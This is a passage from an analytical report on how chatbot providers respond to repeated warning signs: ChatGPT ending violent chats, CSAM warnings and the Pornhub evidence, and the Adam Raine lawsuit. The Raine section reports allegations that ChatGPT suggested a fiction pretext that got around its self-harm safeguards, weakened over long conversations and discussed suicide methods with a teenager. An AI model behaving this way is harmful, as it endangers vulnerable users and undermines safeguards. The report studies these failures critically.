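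If a user's recent chats contain warning signs of possible violence, ChatGPT first becomes more cautious with information that could be misused. It may then end a chat, after which OpenAI may suspend the account. OpenAI bans users who it determines have broken its rules on violent activity. Anthropic's feature also ends chats, but this has no automatic effect on the user's account.

The plan applies to adults as well as teenagers, according to Constantin's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (2026). OpenAI is also working on notifying parents when it suspends a teenager's account for repeated discussion of violence (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Tightens ChatGPT Weapons Rules for Teens and Adds Violence Safeguards*, 2026).

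OpenAI has not defined the warning signs or said how many ended chats lead to a suspension, beyond "multiple". It says it is still working on "how to recognize warning signs reliably" and on when to intervene, so it is introducing an automatic penalty for something it can't yet detect reliably.

OpenAI now has a help page called "Why ChatGPT ended your conversation or temporarily suspended your account over concerns about violence", so the feature has probably begun to reach users. According to the company's general page on account restrictions, users appeal suspensions and other account actions through an emailed link. That page gives appeal routes for warnings, suspensions and closures but none for a single ended chat, for which it refers readers to the page on violence.

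What appears on the screen when a chat closes matters a good deal. OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT can already show people in distress local crisis lines that they can message with one click. A closing message could include the same links. Bot Mutiny's summary of the October plan mentions no such message and no offer of help to adults whose chats ChatGPT ends.

Suspending people after several ended chats also brings back the problem of correlated errors, which affects more than thriller writers. Some people with obsessive-compulsive disorder have unwanted, horrifying thoughts of hurting others and repeatedly ask for reassurance that they won't act on them. In a transcript, this could look much like a fixation on violence. If ChatGPT wrongly ended a chat for one in 100,000 of 800 million weekly users, that would affect 8,000 people a week.

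### Different rules for the same person

If a user writes that they are going to attack a former partner, Anthropic directs Claude to stay in the conversation because someone may be at imminent risk. Under OpenAI's plan, the same message could lead ChatGPT to end the conversation.

The two policies differ partly because they concern different moments. OpenAI presents automatic endings as a way to intervene before a threat becomes imminent, and its response to an imminent and credible threat to others is to notify the police. But a user can go from brooding to a concrete threat within a few messages, and according to Bot Mutiny's summary, the announcement has no exception like Anthropic's for people who seem about to act.

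The disagreement is about whether continuing the conversation makes violence more or less likely. If a chatbot can calm someone, or keep them occupied until the impulse passes, ending the conversation loses that chance. But if its replies keep the person's attention on the grievance, or gradually supply details that help with a plan, each further message increases the danger. Both effects are plausible and may well apply to different people. Neither company has published evidence on which is more common.

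### Whether ending a chat is worth it

The best argument for closing a conversation is that some conversations get worse as they go on. A language model produces each reply from everything written so far, so an hour of violent role-play affects its answer to the next request. Safeguards can weaken in long exchanges, and starting a new chat removes the accumulated text. The interruption also gives the user a moment to stop. Some users in Kireyev's logs escalated after a refusal, and closing the chat at least ends that exchange.

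When Claude ends a chat, most users are only slightly inconvenienced, because they can start another within seconds. Ending a chat by mistake does far less damage than a mistaken ban. It also requires no report to anyone outside the company. It seems a proportionate response to a bored teenager or a hobbyist collecting jailbreaks.

Ending the conversation may do much more harm to someone in distress. A person who has just admitted to violent thoughts, perhaps for the first time, may take a closed chat as confirmation that nobody can bear to hear about those thoughts, and may then hide them from the next chatbot or from a doctor. The same person may also be suicidal, which a system that checks only for danger to others could miss. No published study has tested how distressed people react when a chatbot ends the conversation, so the size of this harm is unknown. A closing message that explains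 the decision and offers a way to reach a human would probably reduce it.

Starting a new chat removes a jailbreaker's accumulated text, but it may also remove everything a vulnerable user has disclosed. Without some record of the earlier conversation, the model may treat the next question as an innocent one from a stranger. OpenAI's plan to let warning signs in recent chats affect later answers reduces this problem, although carrying context between chats also reduces users' privacy.

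A provider could also keep the chat open but refuse anything further on the dangerous subject. The user could still talk to the model, which would keep the context. This would work poorly against a persistent jailbreaker, who benefits from every extra turn, but it may suit a person in crisis better. Anthropic's exception for imminent risk amounts to this policy for the most urgent cases.

### What users do next

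Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published data on what people do after a chatbot ends their chat. They might open a new chat and repeat the request, switch to a competitor with weaker safeguards, call a crisis line or log off for the night. How well the feature works depends on which of these they do.

In place of direct evidence on whether users try again after a chatbot ends a conversation, the closest studies are of refusals. They suggest that many would, since most people who had met a refusal in Grosse and Ebert's survey tried again. But the share might be lower when the chatbot ends the conversation, because starting a new chat takes slightly more effort than rewording a sentence and ending the conversation is a clearer signal than another refusal. Kireyev's logs can't be used to check this because he could not follow people from one conversation to the next.

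The companies could find out fairly easily what users do after a chatbot ends a conversation. They can see whether a user opens a new chat within the hour, returns to the same subject, or clicks on a helpline link. They could also randomly vary the closing message in less serious cases and compare the results. This data would show how long the interruption lasted, but not whether the user was safer.

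OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026. The company didn't announce its plan to end chats until the end of October, so the report can include at most about two months of such cases. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that OpenAI has not committed to publishing even the number of chats it ends automatically.

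## ChatGPT's warnings to people seeking child abuse material

On 16 November 2026, about two weeks after it announced the automatic endings for violent chats, OpenAI described a different response to people who use ChatGPT to look for child sexual abuse material. *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* introduces measures that "interrupt harmful behavior and point people toward help". The user gets a warning, a short suspension and an offer of specialist support. The pornography site Pornhub had already shown its British users a similar warning more than four million times, so there is more evidence about this response than about ending a chat.

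### The warning and the 24-hour pause

When ChatGPT detects an attempt to find child abuse material, it interrupts with a message that explains the consequences and directs the user to specialist support. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI also removes the flagged conversation and pauses the user's access for 24 hours, though the support stays available. Repeated violations may lead to longer restrictions, and eventually to a ban or a report to the authorities.

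OpenAI consulted Protect Children, a Finnish child-protection group, and the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a British charity whose Stop It Now service offers anonymous advice to people worried about their own sexual thoughts or behaviour. It also consulted Caoilte Ó Ciardha, a psychologist at the University of Kent, and Joel Scanlan of the University of Tasmania, who led the evaluation of the Pornhub warnings.

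The pause is milder than closing an account, which OpenAI had treated as justified when users uploaded CSAM. In *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025), OpenAI promised to disrupt "any attempt" to use its models for child sexual exploitation. The new warning is for people who try to find CSAM, so those who upload it probably still face account closure.

A warning also makes a second attempt better evidence of intent. Someone who makes one such request may not know that the law in many places covers AI-generated images, or may have reached the subject by accident. Neither explanation is convincing if the person asks again after reading a warning about the consequences. Escalating at that point is easier to justify than escalating based only on the number of refused prompts.

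This reasoning fails if the first flag was wrong. An adult describing abuse they suffered as a child may decide the warning doesn't apply to them and continue when the pause ends. A second mistaken flag would then make them look like someone who had ignored a warning. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google jointly commissioned guidance from the Tech Coalition, an industry body, on how AI systems should respond when people disclose sexual exploitation.

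OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026), a set of policy proposals from April, had already recommended that AI systems detect "repeated probing or iterative refinement intended to bypass safeguards" and respond by adding friction, slowing the user down or escalating the case. It recommends human review for high-confidence or high-impact cases. OpenAI also wants American states to make clear that attempting to produce child sexual abuse material is a crime even if the model refuses, partly so that the authorities can act against people who repeatedly test safeguards.

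OpenAI suggests that developers who build on its models warn users and make repeated misuse harder, but also that they consider permanently banning accounts for even an attempted violation. A person could therefore get a one-day pause in ChatGPT and a permanent ban from another company's app for the same request.

### Why an interruption might work

The approach draws on situational crime prevention, a branch of criminology that tries to change the setting of an offence rather than the offender. Someone searching alone may feel that nobody is watching, and each search makes the next one easier. A warning shows them that their search has been detected and makes them pause and decide whether to continue. This can work without police contact, as long as the user believes there is a risk.

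The theory assumes that many of these people are undecided, which has some support. *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research suggesting that many new users of CSAM had no previous sexual attraction to children. Others may already want to stop but be afraid to tell anyone, since asking a doctor for help can feel like confessing to a crime. An anonymous helpline removes some of that fear, and a link shown when they search reaches people who would otherwise be very hard to find.

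A warning that the user is not anonymous should be more credible from ChatGPT than from a pornography site, because OpenAI often has the user's email address and can connect the attempt with earlier chats. But knowing this may also make a frightened user less willing to click a help link on the same screen.

### The trial on Pornhub

On 22 February 2021, Pornhub began showing the warning to anyone in the UK who searched for a banned term. It said that the material was illegal and directed people to Stop It Now. Aylo, which operates the site, bans more than 28,000 search terms in several languages, according to the *reThink chatbot evaluation* from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove CSAM from the internet. On 11 March 2022, the charity added a simple chatbot called reThink, which gave prewritten replies. About 80% of the people who used it clicked buttons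 instead of typing.

Pornhub did not suspend anyone under this scheme. People could close the message and go on using the site.

The evaluation covers data up to the end of August 2023. Scanlan and colleagues give a total of 4,400,960 warnings, but this is approximate because some of the early data are missing and the partners' own counts for the period with the chatbot range from 2.2 million to nearly 2.8 million. All these figures count warnings shown, and one person could see many. The evaluation therefore doesn't support WIRED's headline, *A Pornhub Chatbot Stopped Millions From Searching for Child Abuse Videos*.

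#### Changes in searches

The share of Pornhub searches that triggered a warning fell during the project. It was about 101 in every 100,000 in July 2021, when the site showed only the warning, and roughly a fifth lower, at about 80, in July 2022, when it also showed the chatbot. Pornhub switched the chatbot off for four weeks from 6 July 2023, and that month's figure was about 88. This drop and partial rebound would be expected if the chatbot had some effect.

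But nobody assigned users at random to see or not see the messages. The evaluators had no data from before the warning began, so they couldn't measure the effect of the warning itself. Other things were also changing. Pornhub had deleted millions of videos from unverified users in December 2020, and people may gradually have learned to look elsewhere. Aylo kept updating its list of banned terms. The warning's wording also changed twice in the two months before the chatbot was off, which makes the rebound harder to interpret.

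After the chatbot returned in August 2023, the share of searches that triggered a warning was not significantly different from the share before the chatbot existed. This is only weak evidence against the chatbot's effectiveness, because the final period lasted just four weeks, but it deserves as much attention as the rebound.

#### The claim that one warning was enough

The best-known result comes from a year of detailed data, in which 2,178,513 sessions triggered at least one warning and almost 82% of these triggered only one. According to the Lucy Faithfull Foundation's *Chatbot*, a page about the project, a single warning "was enough to deter users in 82% of sessions". Scanlan and colleagues more cautiously write that the pattern "may suggest" that people stopped because of the message.

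Their caution is justified. Sessions with one warning contained about 25 searches on average, so most of these people's searches triggered no warning. Some popular search terms on the list were unmistakable requests for child abuse footage, but others were ambiguous. A person who used an ambiguous term once might never have used another, even without a warning. Without a comparison group that saw no warnings, we can't tell whether 82% is higher than it would have been anyway.

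The problem is compounded because the site defined a session as the history attached to a tracking cookie in one browser, which could cover minutes or months. Someone who saw the warning, opened a private window and searched again would appear as two sessions with one warning each, and both would count as successes.

The order of the searches is somewhat better evidence. In sessions with up to seven warnings, people triggered slightly fewer warnings in the last quarter of their searches than in the first. Sessions with eight or more warnings showed no such decline. These roughly 3,400 sessions, 0.16% of all sessions with a warning, also had a larger share of searches for banned terms. Here persistence does seem to distinguish a small group with a stronger interest in the material, although the group may include bots or people testing the filter.

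Most people who received a warning stayed on the site. More than a third of the sessions with a warning began with a banned search. People in these sessions made 80% fewer searches than others who saw a warning, but opened a similar number of videos.

#### How many people sought help

The chatbot led to 1,656 requests for information about Stop It Now, about one for every 1,700 times it appeared. People followed its link to the Stop It Now website 490 times. The helpline identified 68 calls and chats from 46 people who had probably contacted it because of the project.

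The true number of callers may be higher, because the helpline could count only those who mentioned a chatbot or a warning. It may also be lower, because some of those it counted said they had seen the message on another site. Total use of the helpline rose during the project, but it had already been rising every year.

Forty-six people in about 18 months is few compared with 2.8 million displays, but it is still a useful result for a measure that costs little to run, especially if even a few of them would otherwise have gone on to offend. Visitors from the chatbot also made up about a fifth of new visitors to the charity's site.

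More people might have called the helpline if it had been open when they were using the chatbot. Chatbot use peaked at about 10 p.m., but the helpline closed at 9 p.m. from Monday to Thursday and at 5 p.m. on Fridays, and did not open at weekends. The support OpenAI has promised during the 24-hour pause will be much more useful if it includes a service that is open at night.

The contacts also give some idea of how people experience such a warning. Some sincerely wanted help to change, and a few came back several times. Others only wanted the helpline to remove the message so they could continue, and became angry when it couldn't. Several panicked about the police or prison after a single warning. Some insisted that they had never looked for such material before and never would. They may have been lying, but the list had so many ambiguous terms that a number of them were probably telling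 the truth.

The chatbot handled typed messages badly. Scanlan and colleagues could read only 132 conversations, and about half of the typed ones they examined went wrong in some way. A modern language model would surely do better. Scanlan and colleagues also thought some users needed help with depression or suicidal thoughts more than they needed Stop It Now, and suggested adding a general crisis service such as Samaritans to the warning page.

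#### A weakening response

People responded less as the trial went on, most noticeably after the first three months. Requests for information fell faster than the number of times the chatbot appeared. The evaluators suspect the same users were seeing a message they had already learned to ignore. In *reThink Chatbot*, his slides on the evaluation, Scanlan recommends using deterrence messages in more settings, but changing the page to keep people's attention.

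*Chatbots and warning messages* (Smith, 2024) describes the charity's plans for a second version of the chatbot and a new programme called Project Intercept. A summary by the NWG Network lists plans to extend the chatbot to other adult sites, social media and gaming, and to find a better response to the few users who ignored every warning.

### Experiments with a control group

Some of the same researchers had already run a randomised experiment, reported in *Effects of Automated Messages on Internet Users Attempting to Access "Barely Legal" Pornography* (Prichard, Wortley, Watters and colleagues, 2022). They advertised a fake site for legal pornography with very young-looking adults. Of the people who clicked through and saw no warning, 27% went no further. Of those who saw one of four warnings, between 38% and 52% went no further, depending on the message. The most effective messages were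 that the police can trace computers and that the material may be illegal.

This is the best evidence that a warning can cause some people to stop, and it suggests that OpenAI is right to explain the consequences. But the advertised material was legal, and the researchers measured only one decision, so they couldn't tell whether the people who gave up then looked for the same thing elsewhere.

Yildirim, Nagler, Bonneau and colleagues also tested warnings on Twitter users in *Short of Suspension* (2021). They selected about 4,300 users who had recently used hateful language and who followed an account that Twitter had just suspended. Using accounts created for the study, they warned most of these users that they might be suspended too, and kept the rest as a control group. Over the next week, the warnings reduced the proportion of hateful tweets by about 10%, and by somewhat more when the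 wording was especially respectful. The effect was no longer clear after a month.

A warning from Twitter itself might have worked better than one from a stranger with few followers. Still, the 10% reduction for one week is far smaller than Pornhub's 82% figure, and the Twitter result is more reliable because it has a control group.

Meta changed Facebook's penalties in February 2023 on the theory that explaining a rule prevents repeat violations better than quickly blocking people from posting. Under the new system, most users weren't blocked from posting for a day until their seventh violation. Serious violations, including child exploitation, still brought faster penalties. Meta reported that nearly 80% of users with few violations did not break the rules again within 60 days. That figure has the same weakness as Pornhub's 82%, because many of these people might not have broken the rules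 again under the old system either.

| Setting | Comparison group | What was measured | Time covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy website | Random, no warning | Whether people tried to enter the site | One visit | 27% stopped without a warning, 38–52% with one |
| Twitter | Random, no warning | Proportion of hateful tweets | One week, then a month | About 10% lower after a week |
| Pornhub UK (Scanlan and colleagues) | None without a warning | Share of searches that triggered a warning | July 2021 to August 2023 | About a fifth lower in July 2022 than in July 2021 |
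| Facebook | None | Whether users broke the rules again | 60 days | Nearly 80% did not |

### From a pornography site to ChatGPT

None of these studies tested ChatGPT's combination of a warning, a one-day suspension and the removal of the conversation. The Pornhub trial tested messages alone. The suspension could strengthen the warning's effect by giving the person time to calm down and showing that OpenAI is serious. It could also leave them angry and looking for another service.

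Another reason the risk of displacement is greater on ChatGPT is that Pornhub's users had a legal alternative readily available and mostly took it, while someone whose access to ChatGPT is paused has to go elsewhere or stop. They might turn to an image model that runs on their own computer, where no company can warn them or offer help.

Nobody has measured how often this happens. Scanlan and colleagues acknowledge that some people who seemed to stop may have concluded that Pornhub didn't have the material and moved to another site or the dark web. The Twitter experiment did not track people's activity on other platforms either. Searches on one service could therefore fall without any change in the total amount of abuse material people see.

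OpenAI could learn something about displacement through Lantern, a Tech Coalition programme it has begun to participate in. Companies in Lantern share signals about online child sexual exploitation. If several of them compared what happened to users after a warning, they could see whether the same people appeared on another platform, though they would miss anyone using private software. Sharing signals could also harm people who were wrongly flagged, since one company's mistake could affect them on several other companies' platforms.

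As with the closing messages for ended chats, OpenAI could randomly vary the warning or the length of the pause and compare how many people tried again over several months. Following the same person would be much easier with accounts than it was with Pornhub's cookies. Counting visits to the help services would show whether a longer pause encourages people to seek help or just drives them away.

### Whether warnings would help with distress or violence

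The results are a poor guide to what would help a suicidal user. When warnings about CSAM work, they do so largely by making people afraid of the consequences. A suicidal person has usually done nothing illegal, and a message about penalties might add shame to what they already feel. A day's suspension would also carry the same risks as a closed chat, but for longer.

The offer of help might transfer better, but its take-up on Pornhub was very low, at one request for every 1,700 displays. Crisis links in ChatGPT might have a different rate, because people in distress may be more willing to accept help than people who fear arrest. Still, the Pornhub result shows that people often don't call a phone number they are shown. The evaluators' proposal to let users move directly from the chatbot to a human counsellor seems at least as relevant to suicide as to sexual offending.

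Violence lies somewhere between the two. A warning might stop someone acting on impulse or someone who had assumed nobody was watching. It seems less likely to influence a person who has spent months planning an attack and expects to die or go to prison for it. On Pornhub, the people who continued after many warnings were a tiny minority with a stronger interest in what they were looking for. If the same is true of violence, repeated warnings would mostly stop the people who were least likely to act, and a provider would need another response for the few who remained.

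## Adam Raine: 377 flagged messages and a claim of rule-breaking

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and later confided in it about wanting to die. In August 2025 his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI. They treat his persistence as a worsening warning sign, alleging that the company's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that nobody acted on the flags. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death and argues that he broke its terms by getting around its safeguards.

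### The family's account

The parents filed their lawsuit in San Francisco. Hendrix (2025) reports in *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* that they accused OpenAI of designing a defective product, failing to warn about it, acting negligently and deceiving consumers. They also sued its chief executive, Sam Altman. In October their lawyers, Edelson PC, filed a longer version, the *First Amended Complaint*, which quotes many of Adam's chats. The lawyers chose the extracts, and no court has yet tested them at trial.

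In the family's account, Adam told ChatGPT in December 2024 that he found the possibility of suicide calming. From January it discussed methods with him. Between 22 March and 4 April 2025 he told it about four suicide attempts. ChatGPT often suggested that he reach out to someone or get medical attention, but it continued the conversation each time. When he wrote that he wanted to leave evidence of his plan where someone would find it and stop him, ChatGPT urged him not to leave it there. On the night he died, it answered practical questions about his preparations.

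The family alleges that OpenAI never stopped any of these conversations, though it had the technology to end a chat, redirect the user to help and send messages to a human reviewer. Their lawyers contrast this with ChatGPT's refusals to reproduce copyrighted books. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because those are ordinary refusals, after which a user can keep typing.

The more important allegation is that no person stepped in, and OpenAI's description of its practice is consistent with that. In August 2025, OpenAI described human review only for users who seemed to be planning to harm others, and it was not referring self-harm cases to the police.

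### What the flags recorded

Of the 377 flagged messages, 181 scored above 50% for confidence that they concerned self-harm, and 23 scored above 90%. More than half scored 50% or lower, and a provider could reasonably hesitate to act on any one of them alone. But even a system that alerted a person only for scores above 90% could have done so 23 times.

The table combines the complaint's figures with those in *News Alert* (2025), a summary by the family's lawyers.

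| Month | Chats per day | Share containing self-harm language | Flagged messages per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | not given | not given | 2–3 |
| January 2025 | a few dozen | 1.6% | not given |
| March 2025 | 200 | 11% | not given |
| April 2025 | 300 | 17% | more than 20 |

The share of Adam's chats with self-harm language rose more than tenfold in about three months. This is better evidence than the rise in weekly flags because it accounts for the large increase in his use of ChatGPT.

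Seventeen per cent of 300 chats a day is about 50, or roughly 350 a week, but the complaint gives only "over 20" flagged messages a week. Either the classifier missed most of what the lawyers counted, or the two counts measure different things. The lawyers may have included ChatGPT's replies. They also stress that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did. Some of those mentions were probably in messages urging him to call a suicide crisis line, so the number alone doesn't show that the chatbot was encouraging him.

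The timing of the scores also matters, because only scores calculated while Adam was alive could have alerted anyone. The family alleges that OpenAI's systems tracked the conversations in real time. But OpenAI also offers its moderation tool to outside developers, so the family's lawyers could have run the chat logs through it after his death. OpenAI's internal records would be the best evidence of when the scores were calculated.

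According to the complaint, the last photograph Adam uploaded, which showed his preparations, scored 0% for self-harm risk. If so, a system that judged each item separately failed at the most dangerous moment. Adam's persistence was informative because months of earlier messages made clear the meaning of a picture that a classifier could not interpret by itself. This is the best argument in the case for keeping some record of a user's history.

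### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI responded in court on 25 November 2025. Claims Journal (2025) reported that the company called the death a tragedy but said a full reading of the chats showed ChatGPT had not caused it. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT had directed Adam more than 100 times to crisis resources and people he trusted. The company also said he had told the chatbot that he had suffered from recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he ever used it and that people around him had ignored his repeated cries for help.

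Separately, OpenAI says Adam broke three rules, according to Gizmodo: minors need a parent's permission to use ChatGPT, nobody may use it for suicide or self-harm, and nobody may get around its safety measures. The last rule comes from the terms of use, which forbid users to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations", according to *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*. OpenAI also pointed to a help page that tells users not to rely on ChatGPT's output without checking it.

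Particle.news' *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen's Suicide* adds that the company raised comparative fault, which lets a court reduce damages if the injured person was partly to blame. The claim that Raine broke the rules could therefore reduce damages even if a jury found that ChatGPT contributed to his death.

The family barely disputes some of these points. In their complaint, they quote a message in which Adam said he had been suicidal since he was about 11, and they acknowledge that ChatGPT kept suggesting help. The two sides disagree about what these facts imply. Earlier suicidal thoughts make it harder to show that the chatbot caused his death, but they also made him more vulnerable to a chatbot that discussed methods with him.

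The 100 referrals are similarly ambiguous. They show that ChatGPT often did what OpenAI had trained it to do, but also that the response wasn't working, because Adam kept returning to the subject and reported new attempts. A provider that could count the referrals could have noticed this long before the hundredth. And if the family is right that ChatGPT sometimes gave dangerous information alongside a crisis line number, including the number did little to make those answers safe.

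Outsiders can't yet check much of this. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), the original complaint quoted selected parts of chats that needed more context, and the company gave the full transcripts to the court under seal. In December 2025, OpenAI added that the family wanted only some of the transcripts to stay sealed and that the court would decide what to make public.

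### Who suggested the pretext

The circumvention argument depends heavily on a few exchanges in which Adam presented his questions as research for fiction. Jay Edelson, a lawyer for the family, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for "engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act".

According to the complaint, ChatGPT was the first to suggest that Adam's questions might be for a piece of writing. In March 2025, after answering a question about suicide methods, it offered to help if he was asking for that purpose, and added that it was also there for him if his reasons were personal. When Adam asked for something more specific, it at first gave him crisis resources instead. He then said he was working on a character, and it complied. The lawyers conclude that ChatGPT had taught him how to get past its own safeguards.

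The order of events supports them, but it doesn't prove that he learned the pretext there. Fiction is a familiar excuse, and he might have used it in a chat the lawyers didn't quote. The full transcripts could settle this.

Who thought of it first may matter less than what Adam had already told ChatGPT. On 10 March, he had written that he often fantasised about killing himself. A claim to be writing fiction deserves much less trust from someone who has said that than from a stranger. The family alleges that OpenAI's guidelines made the problem worse by telling the model to assume good intentions and not to ask users what they intended. If that is right, ChatGPT was instructed not to question Adam's story even though his earlier messages gave it reason to doubt him.

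The pretext also explains only some of the chats. Those quoted from after 22 March are mostly about Adam's own attempts and don't involve a character. On the last night he told ChatGPT what his preparations were for, and it replied, "I know what you're asking, and I won't look away from it." The argument that he deceived the chatbot fits the exchange about a character much better than it fits this final conversation.

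### Safeguards in long conversations

On the day the parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that in long interactions "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but give an answer that violates its safeguards after many more messages. OpenAI said it had learned this over time and was working to prevent it. It also said that harmful content sometimes got through because a classifier had underestimated its severity.

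OpenAI made this admission in general terms. It did not say that the problem had affected Adam, or when it had discovered the problem. The family alleges that the company knew earlier and concealed it.

Their lawyers also cite figures from the technical report that OpenAI published with GPT-5 in August 2025. GPT-4o, the model Adam used, scored 100% on a single-prompt test of self-harm instructions, but 73.5% on a test with several rounds of conversation. The second test may have been harder in other ways too, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of length alone. But the perfect score on single prompts was a poor guide to how the model would behave with someone who used it for hours a day.

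If safeguards weaken on their own, it becomes hard to define a bypass. A user who invents a story is trying to get past a safeguard, but a lonely teenager who keeps talking may get the same result without meaning to.

OpenAI's changing instructions to its models are also in dispute. *OpenAI Removed Safeguards Before Teen's Suicide, Amended Lawsuit Claims* (Ostrovsky, 2025) traces them from 2022, when the guidelines told ChatGPT to refuse conversations about self-harm. In May 2024 OpenAI replaced this with an instruction not to "change or quit the conversation" and a ban on encouraging or enabling self-harm. In February 2025 it published a list of disallowed content that omitted self-harm, but kept the ban elsewhere in the document.

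The lawyers describe these changes as the deliberate removal of protections to keep users engaged, and they note that Adam's use of ChatGPT soared after February. That timing is weak evidence of cause, since one person's use could have risen for other reasons. They have a better case about how hard the instructions were to follow. Edelson overstates it by calling the two instructions of May 2024 contradictory, because a person can keep listening to someone while refusing to discuss methods. But a model would have to do both consistently over hundreds of messages, and OpenAI says its safeguards are least reliable in long conversations.

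### Breach or warning sign

Adam could have broken a rule and been in danger at the same time. However much blame a court may assign to each party, a provider whose system has flagged a user's messages has to decide what to do while that user is still alive.

If the messages were violations, OpenAI could have responded with its usual warnings and account closures. Yet Adam was still using his account on the night he died. The rule would be more credible as a safety measure if OpenAI had enforced it before his death.

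Enforcing the rules might not have saved Raine. Closing his account would have had the real benefit of cutting off the information that ChatGPT was allegedly giving him. But it would also have ended a relationship he depended on, without alerting his parents or preventing him from using another chatbot.

There is a reasonable case for some kind of circumvention rule. No model can detect every lie, and a chatbot that distrusted everyone who said they were writing fiction would fail many honest writers. A company that took sensible precautions shouldn't be responsible for everything a determined user manages to extract.

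But under American product liability law, manufacturers are generally expected to plan for misuse they can foresee. Grosse and Ebert's survey found that attempts to get around a refusal are common among regular chatbot users, and OpenAI's help page lists them among the reasons for a warning. The company will find it difficult to argue that such misuse was unforeseeable, especially if ChatGPT suggested the pretext.

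Treating persistence as a warning sign requires more work from the provider. If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each of the estimated 1.2 million people a week whose chats show signs of suicidal planning or intent, that would take 200,000 hours a week, or about 5,000 full-time staff. Reviewing only people whose flags had risen for several weeks, or who had disclosed an attempt, would take far fewer staff, but nobody has published how many users meet those criteria.

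A rising count of flagged messages would, by itself, also pick out novelists. But Adam's account contained information that a writer's usually would not. He had given his age as 16, described several suicide attempts as his own and uploaded photographs of injuries. A person reading those conversations would quickly have seen that the flags were not a false alarm.

Flags can help only if the provider has planned a response to them. In April 2025 ChatGPT had no alerts for parents, and the policy OpenAI stated that August ruled out contacting the police. That left a reviewer with options inside the chat, such as a firm refusal to discuss methods or a direct offer to connect Raine to a crisis counsellor.

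Raine's parents want OpenAI to end conversations automatically when suicide or self-harm methods come up, and to require age checks and parental consent for minors (Los Angeles Times, 2025). Ending the chat would have prevented the exchanges described in their complaint, but it is the opposite of what Anthropic tells Claude to do when a user may be at imminent risk. Continuing the conversation while refusing to discuss methods would address much of the parents' concern, as long as the model kept refusing.

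### Similar lawsuits and the first rulings

On 3 February 2026, the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) joined the Raines' lawsuit with 11 other cases against OpenAI. The Raines and another plaintiff, First County Bank, had opposed joining the cases, and OpenAI had supported it. The judge paused all 12 cases until a coordinating judge could take over, and barred further challenges to the complaints in the meantime. According to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), the plaintiffs' lawyers had told the court that they planned to file more cases.

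The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) shows that five of the eight cases in the original request for coordination concern deaths, of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. Axios' *OpenAI faces seven more suits over safety, mental health* (2025) reported that seven of the lawsuits were filed together in November 2025, alleging psychological injuries as well as suicides. The plaintiffs who asked for coordination expected OpenAI to use the same defences in all eight cases, so a decision about rule-breaking in one could affect the others.

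In April 2026 a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused to halt a related lawsuit in favour of a case in the state courts. The lawsuit concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, and whose estate blames ChatGPT for his suicide. Seeborg had substantial doubt that the state case would resolve every issue, according to the Daily Journal (2026). His order and the February one dealt with how and where the cases should proceed, and neither decided whether a user's breach of the terms protects the company.

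More plaintiffs came forward in the autumn. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) counted eight lawsuits by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs in one week of October. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three new cases that week, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. A North Carolina couple have made a similar claim against Google, alleging that its Gemini chatbot, which their 13-year-old daughter used on a school laptop, coached her in planning suicide (Law360, *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*).

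OpenAI has used a different defence in a lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, where the gunman was a ChatGPT user. It argues that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. OpenAI would find it much harder to claim ignorance in the Raine case if the family can show that the 377 flags existed before Adam died.

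How courts treat these flags will affect what providers do with them. If a flag counts as proof that a company knew about a danger, a cautious company might flag less, or ban anyone who mentions suicide. If a user's violation of the terms excuses the company, it has less reason to act on the flags it already collects. Judging a provider by what it did after repeated flags would avoid rewarding these responses, but to be fair, a court would also have to consider how many similar flags turn out to be wrong.

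## How crisis lines treat people who test, repeat or abuse calls

Crisis lines have dealt for decades with people who call repeatedly, make prank calls, insult the staff, or say they are about to die and refuse help. They seldom base their response on the number of calls alone, because a counsellor can ask what is going on and act on the answer. Some of their rules have little evidence behind them, but they are more specific than most of what AI companies have published about repeated flags.

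### Silent calls, pranks and tests

When a child wrote to apologise for a prank call, the British children's helpline Childline replied that it regards such calls as "testing the service". It said some children make them out of boredom or peer pressure, but many want to find out whether a counsellor will listen even if they say something very rude. Counsellors never tell a child off for joking, but they take what the child says seriously, so they may pass information on if a child makes up a story about someone in danger.

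Volunteers at Ireland's Childline refer to crank calls as "testing" calls, according to The Journal's *How to be a Childline volunteer* (2022), and stay respectful so that the caller will trust them later. Child Helpline International, a global network of child helplines, published the Childline India Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions on Child Helplines* (2003), which covers silent, bogus and crank calls and advises that "the challenge is to convert these callers into potential callers of the service." For silent calls, the British Red Cross's *Silent callers* suggests waiting, asking yes-or-no questions, and inviting the caller to tap the receiver. If nothing works, the operator gives the opening hours and invites the caller to call back.

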